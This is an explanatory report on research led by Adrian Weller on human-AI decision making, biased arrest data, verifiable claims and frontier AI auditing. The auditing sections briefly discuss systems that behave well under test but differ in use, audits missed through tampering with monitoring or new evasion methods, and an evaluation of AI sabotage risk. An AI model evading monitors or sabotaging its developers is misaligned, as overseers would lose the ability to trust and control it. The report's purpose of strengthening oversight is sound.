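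In the earlier concept vector example, a firm "yes" sent (4, 1) to the second part of the network. A 60% "yes" would send (2.4, 1.8), a mixture of the vectors for "present" and "absent". Models trained only on firm labels performed poorly on such mixtures. In simulations, even a little uncertainty made corrections much less useful.

With the workers' real answers, some corrections changed a wrong species to the right one and others did the reverse. Training on uncertain labels recovered part of the loss, but in the simulations, training with too much uncertainty did harm.

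Words for confidence are also hard to convert into numbers. The original bird dataset recorded confidence only as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely", and the percentage the researchers assigned to "probably" could change the model's accuracy dramatically. Asking workers for percentages directly is better, but they tended to rate unlikely features too low and likely ones too high, often rounding to 0% or 100%.

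Collins and colleagues fed these answers into the models afterwards, so the workers never saw a model's prediction. The study therefore can't show whether people would reconsider a correction after seeing its effect. The workers also weren't bird experts, and about half of the photographs were ones the models usually got wrong. An ornithologist would presumably be unsure less often, but still couldn't see a tail hidden by a branch.

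### Showing a list of possible answers

A prediction set is one way to show users how uncertain a model is. It is a list of possible answers built to contain the correct one with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. In the simplest version, a developer takes 100 photographs with known labels and checks the probability the model gave to each correct label. If that probability was at least 8% for 90 of the photographs, 8% becomes the threshold. For a new photograph, the model lists every label that reaches the threshold, perhaps otter (50%), beaver (30%) and seal (12%). About 90% of these lists will contain the correct label, as long as the new photographs resemble the old ones.

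Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, tested whether these lists help people. Thirty online workers classified 18 small photographs. Half of them saw the model's single best guess and half saw a list:

| Average result | Single guess | List |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76% | 76% |
| Reported usefulness (1 to 10) | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Reported trust in the model (1 to 10) | 5.9 | 8.0 |

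According to the paper's abstract, lists improve the performance of human-AI teams over a single guess, but this experiment found no gain in accuracy. The choice of photographs even favoured the lists, since for six of the 18 the model's best guess was wrong but its list contained the right answer. With 15 people in each group, the test could have missed a small benefit. But the rise in trust without a rise in accuracy is a reason for caution, because people who trust a model more may check it less.

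The lists can also be too long. One common method gave more than 15 labels for a fifth of the test images. Babbar and colleagues therefore trained a model to leave some images to the person without advice, which shortened the lists for the rest. In a second experiment, with 60 people, this raised accuracy from 67% to 76%.

The researchers had picked the 15 images to show what the method could do, so the nine-point gain does not indicate the average benefit. For 12 of the images, both lists contained the right answer and the new list was shorter. For the other three, the ordinary list contained only wrong answers, and people who saw it gave one of those answers 93% of the time.

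Later experiments may be more favourable. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) cites one titled *Conformal prediction sets improve human decision making*. Conformal prediction is the technique that produces the lists.

### Choosing when to show advice

If bad advice misleads people, it may be better not to show it to those who would do well without it. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces Modiste, a tool that learns what kind of help each person needs. Four of the seven authors list the Turing as an affiliation.

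Modiste starts with no information about the user. After each answer, it records the question, the help it gave and whether the user was right. For a new question, it uses similar earlier ones to estimate the user's error rate with each kind of help. If someone got 4 in 10 biology questions wrong alone and 2 in 10 wrong with a language model's answer, Modiste will usually show the model's answer. It also sometimes tries less-used options in case they turn out better.

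The researchers tested Modiste on 80 online workers. Thirty of them each classified 100 animal pictures, either alone, with a model's prediction, or with the consensus of other people. The researchers had blurred or otherwise corrupted the pictures so that no single kind of help worked best. People could recognise birds unaided, while the model was reliable on deer and cats, and the consensus on horses and frogs. The better version of Modiste led to fewer errors than any fixed policy.

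The other 50 workers each answered 60 quiz questions on mathematics, biology, computer science and US foreign policy. Modiste worked better than giving no help, but no better than always showing the language model's answer, because most participants did better with the model. The model was text-davinci-003, which is far weaker than the models of 2026, so there would now be even less reason to hide the answer on questions like these. Personalised help seems most useful where the person and the model are good at different things, as they were by design in the picture test.

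### From online tasks to professional work

The participants Babbar and colleagues call "experts" were online workers naming everyday objects. Radiologists know far more than the public about X-rays and may be better at rejecting a bad suggestion. They also work under time pressure and may use the same system thousands of times, which could make them more careful or less careful.

Feedback is a bigger obstacle for Modiste, whose users learned after every answer whether they had been right. A doctor may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was correct, and a judge who refuses bail never learns what the defendant would have done if released. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that delayed feedback would need a different method.

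The weaknesses these experiments found probably exist in professional work too, since professionals can also be overconfident or follow a wrong suggestion. But the percentages shouldn't be applied to professionals, because they depend on who took part and how often the researchers chose to make the model wrong.

### Equal offending and unequal records

In criminal justice, even the correct answers in the data are doubtful. Models for predicting crime usually learn from arrests, because nobody has a full record of offences. Suppose that two groups of 1,000 people offend equally but that the police watch group B more closely:

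| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who offend | 200 | 200 |
| Share of offenders whom the police record | 5% | 15% |
| People with a police record | 10 | 30 |

A model trained on these records would estimate a risk of 1% for group A and 3% for group B. If policing stayed the same, next year's arrests would match these estimates, so checking the model against new arrests wouldn't reveal the problem.

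Butcher, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) looked for such a gap in real data in *Racial Disparities in the Enforcement of Marijuana Violations in the US*. Four of the six authors, including Weller and Ashurst, gave the Turing as an affiliation. For each county, the researchers divided the number of marijuana incidents police recorded by an estimate of the number of offences committed, then compared the results for Black and white people. In the example above, this "enforcement ratio" would be 15% divided by 5%, or 3.

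The police data covered 2,083 counties from 2017 to 2019. To estimate offences, the researchers took the number of days on which people reported using marijuana in a national survey and applied it to each county's population by race, age, sex and poverty. The ratio was above 2 in 1,494 counties, about 70%, and above 5 in 734. It was below 0.5 in only 13.

Part of the gap may come from where people buy marijuana. Among men aged 18 to 25 living above the poverty line, 35% of Black users had last bought it in a public place, compared with 20% of white users. When the researchers counted days of buying in public instead of days of use, the number of counties with a ratio above 2 fell to 574, still more than a quarter of the counties studied.

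Legalising marijuana didn't remove the disparity. Recorded incidents fell in all six states studied that had legalised it, but the enforcement ratio rose in four. The offences that remained, such as using marijuana in public, may be more common among Black users.

The study can't show why police recorded any particular person. Most incidents were for possession, which officers usually discover through a search, and the data don't include the reason for the search. The estimates also rely on people reporting their own drug use honestly. Black respondents may under-report more, though Butcher and colleagues judge that this couldn't explain a gap of this size. The results are strong evidence of unequal enforcement and weaker evidence of deliberate discrimination. The distinction matters less to somebody building a risk model, because the arrest data are skewed whether or not the discrimination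 was deliberate.

In *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) estimated the offences missing from arrest records, added them to real records and compared the risk scores of Black and white people. The racial gap in scores was wider among people with similar estimated offending than among people with similar arrest records.

In the example above, a score based on past arrests gives the same result for two people who each have one arrest. But if two people offend equally often, the one in group B will on average have three times as many arrests and so a higher score. The size of the real effect depends on the estimate of how many offences are missing from the data, which nobody can check directly.

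Researchers can do this work in the US because police forces there publish detailed data. In *Transparency, Governance and Regulation of Algorithmic Tools Deployed in the Criminal Justice System*, Zilka, Sargeant and Weller (2022) asked a more basic question about the UK, which was what tools the police and courts use. They surveyed tools ranging from data systems to risk prediction and found that it was hard to learn what a tool was for or who used it. The information that existed often lacked the detail needed for a proper evaluation. A survey like this can show that outsiders can't assess the tools, but not whether the tools are accurate or fair.

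### Explanations and oversight inside organisations

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Bhatt, Xiang, Weller and colleagues interviewed people about how their organisations used explanations of a model's decisions. Most explanations went to the engineers who had built the model and wanted to find its faults. Few reached the people affected by the model, such as rejected loan applicants, who are a common example in arguments for explainable AI.

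Five years later, Jorgensen, Brogle and colleagues, again including Weller, created Fabric, a public repository of AI systems in use, and described it in *Documenting Deployment with Fabric* (2025). They too interviewed practitioners, but asked about the whole system, including how work passes through it, what safeguards surround it and where a person checks the output. Readers can use Fabric to look up individual systems and compare their safeguards, whereas the 2020 study gives a general picture of one technique.

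Both studies depend on what organisations are willing to tell researchers. An organisation with weak safeguards has less reason to take part, so neither study reliably shows how common good practice is. A description of a safeguard also doesn't show that the safeguard works.

### Where the evidence agrees and clashes

The clearest conflict is between the 2018 survey of public opinion and the police data. In the survey, 94% of the Mechanical Turk workers thought it fair to use a defendant's own criminal history, but the marijuana study suggests that a criminal history partly reflects how closely the police were watching. Participants weren't told this, and some might have answered differently if they had been.

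Unequal records also limit what a fairness certificate can prove. In the example with two groups, a perfect predictor of arrests would flag 10 people from group A and 30 from group B. It would pass a test of equal error rates because it makes no mistakes in either group when checked against the police record. But it would flag 5% of the actual offenders in group A and 15% of those in group B. A company could give an auditor a valid zero-knowledge proof that the predictor passed the test without either of them learning about this difference.

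Organisations in the Fabric interviews commonly rely on a person to check a system's output. In the experiments, people often followed misleading lists, and some of their corrections made a model worse. They had little training and nothing at stake, so their failures don't prove that human oversight fails in a bank or a hospital. An organisation could test its own reviewers by slipping known errors into their ordinary work and counting how many they catch.

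## Policy reports, workshops and advice to government

The main policy reports that Weller has co-authored deal with how a company can back up its statements about its AI systems, and who should check them. An organisation that tests its own reviewers faces the same problem, because it still has to convince outsiders that it ran the test and reported the results honestly.

### Claims that outsiders can check

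By 2019 more than 80 organisations had published ethical principles for AI. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) argued that outsiders can rarely tell whether a company follows its principles. Such principles are not binding and often give no clear guidance in a given case, and outsiders lack most of the facts needed to judge a company's conduct. Airline passengers, by comparison, rely on laws, technology and safety institutions rather than a manufacturer's publicity.

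The report therefore recommends that developers make verifiable claims, which are statements precise enough to be false and for which people can produce evidence and arguments about how likely they are to be true. "We act in society's interests" is too vague. "We follow the data rules we have published" is better, because a single breach would refute it. Mathematical proof isn't required. The report borrows a method from the nuclear and aviation industries, in which a company states a claim, supplies evidence, and explains how the evidence supports the claim.

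Competition is another reason to want such claims, because a developer that can't tell whether its rivals take precautions is under pressure to skip its own.

The report makes ten recommendations:

| Type | What the report recommends |
|---|---|
| Institutional | A task force on auditing by third parties; "red team" exercises, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses; rewards for outsiders who find bias or safety faults; sharing of information about AI incidents |
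| Software | Audit trails, which record how developers built a system and what it did; research on interpretability; shared tools for protecting privacy in machine learning |
| Hardware | Security features for AI chips; a precise measurement of the computing power used in one project; more public money for academics' computing |

The hardware recommendations would help auditors and academics check a company's work. An auditor who knows a company's total computing power can notice when the project under audit uses only part of it, and ask about the rest. Academics need computing power of their own to repeat a company's tests.

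### Checking a privacy claim

Suppose an online translation service, whose customers upload contracts and medical letters, announces that "our system protects users' privacy". That claim is too broad to test, so the company has to break it into narrower ones. Brundage and colleagues distinguish three dangers: somebody may read the raw documents, extract private information from the trained model, or gain access to the model itself.

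The company could deal with the first by claiming that documents used for training never leave the customer's device. This is possible with federated learning, in which each device trains a copy of the model on its own documents and sends back only the resulting changes. An outsider would need to inspect the code and confirm that the company really runs it. Remote attestation helps with that confirmation by having a machine sign a statement of which software it is running, using a secret key kept in isolated memory.

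A trained model can still memorise passages from the documents. The company could respond by claiming that it trained the model with differential privacy of a stated strength. A survey with coin flips illustrates the idea. Each person flips a coin and answers honestly if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. If 40% of people say "yes", about 25 percentage points come from random answers and the other 15 from the honest half, so the true share is about 30%. But nobody can tell whether a particular person's "yes" was honest or came from the coin.

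To check the company's version, an outsider would need either the stated strength, the training code and the logs, or a cryptographic proof such as *Confidential-DPproof*. A red team could also try to extract customers' text from the model.

Evidence of protection against theft might be the use of a secure enclave, an isolated part of a computer that is hard to read even for somebody who has broken into the rest. The report cites an image classifier that took 12.9 minutes per pass through its training data and reached 90.8% accuracy inside an enclave, compared with 12.3 minutes and 92.4% outside. These differences are small, but the test used an ordinary processor. In 2020 the specialised chips used to train the largest models had no such enclaves.

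Even all this evidence would not show that the company protects privacy in every sense a customer might mean. Differential privacy masks each person's contribution, but a model can still learn that letters from a certain clinic usually concern diabetes, which reveals something about every patient there. More generally, the report acknowledges that narrow claims are easier to verify, but people usually care about the broad ones. Verification also achieves little if nobody asks for it, or if the people harmed cannot make the company change.

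### What Weller and the Turing contributed

Weller is 46th of the report's 59 authors. After the five lead authors, the list runs roughly in order of contribution, so his part was probably modest. He is not listed among the participants in the San Francisco workshop of April 2019 that started the project. He is the only author who gives the Turing as an affiliation, and the acknowledgements mention no funding from it. He seems to have contributed in a personal capacity, and nothing suggests that the institute commissioned or endorsed the report. The report is also not a safe guide to Weller's own opinions, because it carries a warning that most of its authors may not agree with all of it.

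Weller had a larger part in the sequel, *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, *Science*, 2021), which kept the seven institutional and software proposals and dropped the three on hardware. He is one of five equal contributors named directly after the lead author, and the article lists the Turing among his funders.

In the kind of audit the article describes, an auditor sees restricted information and then either vouches for the company's claims or publishes the findings in anonymous or summary form. Secure multi-party computation, the method behind *Blind Justice*, could let the auditor check some claims without seeing the sensitive data. Avin and colleagues add that audits build trust only if people trust the auditors and failing an audit has real consequences.

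Neither publication clearly led to a change in policy. In July 2021, Twitter offered rewards to people who found bias in its image-cropping algorithm. The 2020 report had proposed this kind of scheme, but the article contains no claim that the report inspired Twitter's. The European Commission had proposed rules on incident sharing, audit trails and outside auditors before the article appeared.

### From single claims to whole companies

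*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) covers the auditing proposal in much more detail. Weller is one of its 48 authors and lists only Cambridge as his affiliation. Another author, Ali Shahin Shamsabadi, worked on cryptographic proofs at the Turing but lists Brave Software, so he had apparently left the institute. The only author who lists the Turing, Vasilios Mavroudis, has no known connection with Safe and Ethical AI.

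The paper covers developers of "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. Auditors would verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its systems and practices against outside standards. The paper groups the risks into deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, failures of information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

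Its main argument is that auditors should examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how its managers make decisions. A test might correctly find that a public chatbot refuses dangerous requests but still give a misleading picture of the company. The company may use a less restricted version internally, or connect the chatbot to new tools a week later. A model that behaves well in conversation may cause harm when it carries out a long chain of actions. Thieves could also copy the model and run it without safeguards.

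Since no audit can check everything, the paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Its cost estimates are very rough:

| Level | Time and access | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Usually a few weeks; tests of one system, some internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Differences between documents and actual practice |
| AAL-2 | Months; deeper access to systems, internal records and staff | $1 million or more | Problems in areas not sampled, sophisticated fraud |
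| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to all models, and authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Tampering with the monitoring equipment itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several audit teams | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They also want certificates to lapse when a system changes materially, because a finding can go out of date within days.

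The 2020 report recommended only a task force to study auditing. Its 2026 successor describes what auditors should do and proposes a body to oversee them, modelled on the one that supervises American financial auditors. The later paper is narrower in that its risk groups don't include fairness, one of the four properties on which the 2020 report concentrated, along with safety, security and privacy. A bank's loan model would fall outside the scheme altogether. The programme's work on cryptography fits the scheme better, since AAL-3 calls for cryptographic proof of how a company trained its models.

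### How far outside auditing has come

The paper's survey of current practice ends in December 2025, when auditing of this kind did not exist. Most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers. Those with more worked under confidential contracts, and companies sometimes didn't name them. Assessments covered a single point in time and mostly examined models. There were some exceptions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its AI, and the paper counts this review among the first AAL-1 audits. British and American government institutes had also tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed.

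According to the paper, AAL-2 audits would become practical by mid-2026 if companies invested in them. *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, published in July 2026, still described evaluations of models in isolation and a market in which responsible AI can't be distinguished from imitations. It argues for its own certification scheme, and stressing what is missing helps that argument. Neither paper can show whether any company had passed an AAL-2 audit by the end of 2026.

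Companies have good reason to worry about access, because auditors at the higher levels would see trade secrets and a leaked model could be dangerous. The paper suggests that auditors work on company premises or inside secure computing environments. OpenMined, which makes open-source privacy software, has tried such an environment with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, using enclaves on Nvidia's H100 chips. This was progress since 2020, but the test covered only small systems not in commercial use. Auditors also can't easily tell what a company has left out, and an employee could carry a model out of the building on a USB stick.

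Cost is a weaker objection for the richest developers, which spend billions on computing. The greater danger is that only careful companies will pay for audits, which is an argument for requiring audits by law or as a condition of government contracts. Finding qualified auditors may be harder than funding the audits.

Independence looks like the most difficult problem. Companies usually choose and pay their auditors, and the paper cites Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can go wrong. Rules in other fields treat a client that supplies 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees as a threat to the firm's independence. There are so few frontier developers that an AI auditor could hardly stay below that. Many of the experts also own shares in the companies. The paper recommends that someone other than the audited company pay at AAL-3, but doesn't say who. Some of its authors work for organisations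 that assess or insure AI systems, which could gain business from the proposal. This is another reason to have a separate body supervise the auditors, though it doesn't refute the argument.

### Workshops with regulators and hospitals

Weller's programme also brought researchers together with the officials who would have to apply such ideas. Weller lists a series called Workshops on Data Protection, AI and Fairness, which the Turing ran with the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) in 2021 and 2022. No workshop programme, list of participants or account of the results has been found.

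In March 2023 the ICO published a new chapter of guidance, *How do we ensure fairness in AI?* It covers the difference between fairness in data protection law and "algorithmic fairness", the kind that researchers measure with group rates. The ICO's *Guidance on AI and data protection* says that the update followed requests from UK industry. No document connects it with the workshops, although its subject and timing are consistent with their influence. The workshops are separate from the guidance on explaining AI decisions that the ICO and the Turing's Public Policy Programme issued in 2020.

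The 2023 workshop *Privacy and Fairness in AI for Health* is better documented. Its organisers wanted to reduce the risk of unfair decisions and information leaks when hospitals use machine learning, and to design ways to audit these systems. They planned to show regulators recent research and to let regulators tell researchers about the problems regulators faced. Like the bank, a hospital can't check its tools for bias without using personal records that people want protected.

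The morning talks were about privacy. Borja Balle of DeepMind spoke on differential privacy, Shruti Tople of Microsoft on privacy and causal reasoning, and Hamed Haddadi of Imperial College London on federated learning and secure enclaves. Haddadi was also chief scientist at Brave Software, where Shamsabadi later worked. In the afternoon, Brent Mittelstadt of Oxford spoke on fair AI for health, and Aurélien Bellet of the French institute Inria on the intersection of fairness and privacy.

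Weller then chaired an hour-long panel on what prevents people from using these techniques in practice. The panel included Mark Durkee of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body, and Clíodhna Ní Ghuidhir of NICE, which assesses treatments for the National Health Service. It also included Xiao Liu, a doctor and researcher at University Hospitals Birmingham who was co-leading a project on bias in medical datasets; Alisha Davies, who led health work in a Turing programme on AI for science and government; and Blaise Thomson, who ran Bitfount, a company that sells federated learning. The participants suited the organisers' purpose, but the workshop's website lists no resulting recommendations, joint project or audit framework.

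Most of Weller's other events were for researchers. Since 2015 he has helped organise many workshops at the main machine learning conferences, on privacy, interpretability and cooperation between people and machines, and he was one of four programme chairs of the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024. At the Turing he co-organised meetings on data protection law and on data trusts in 2018. The event on AI and journalism took place on 11 April 2025. According to Lancaster University's *How AI is shaping journalism and journalism is shaping AI*, members of ELSA, a European Union research project, met at the Turing during the day, and a public talk followed at the Royal Institution.

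### Advisory posts

Weller lists many outside posts, mostly without giving dates. He belongs to the World Economic Forum's council on the future of AI, has joined the AI Council of CSIS, a think tank in Washington, and advises Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy. Four of his other posts are:

| Body | What it does or did | Weller's role |
|---|---|---|
| Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation | Advised the UK government on data and AI; founded in 2018 | Former member of its advisory board |
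| UNESCO ad hoc expert group | Drafted the recommendation on AI ethics that member states adopted in 2021 | Former member |
| House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems | Held an inquiry into autonomous weapons in 2023 | Specialist adviser |
| International Association for Safe and Ethical AI | Brings together people who work on AI safety and ethics | Board member |

These were personal appointments, and none of them made the Turing or its programme a partner of any of these bodies. They show that officials and colleagues valued his advice, but not what he advised or whether anyone followed it. A specialist adviser helps a Lords committee understand technical evidence, but the committee's members decide what to recommend. The UNESCO group did produce a text, but its members wrote it collectively and his contribution is not recorded separately.

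The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation has the most connections with the programme. Weller sat on its board, and Durkee joined the health workshop. In 2023 the centre, since renamed the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, published its report on access to demographic data, and Ashurst and Weller published their survey on fairness without such data. The two publications show a shared interest, but correspondence or citations would be needed to show that one influenced the other.

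No known grant, staff move or joint paper links Safe and Ethical AI to the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government. *Frontier AI Auditing* discusses the institute's tests, but none of the paper's authors lists the institute as an affiliation. Individual researchers may still have advised the institute or moved there without leaving a public record.
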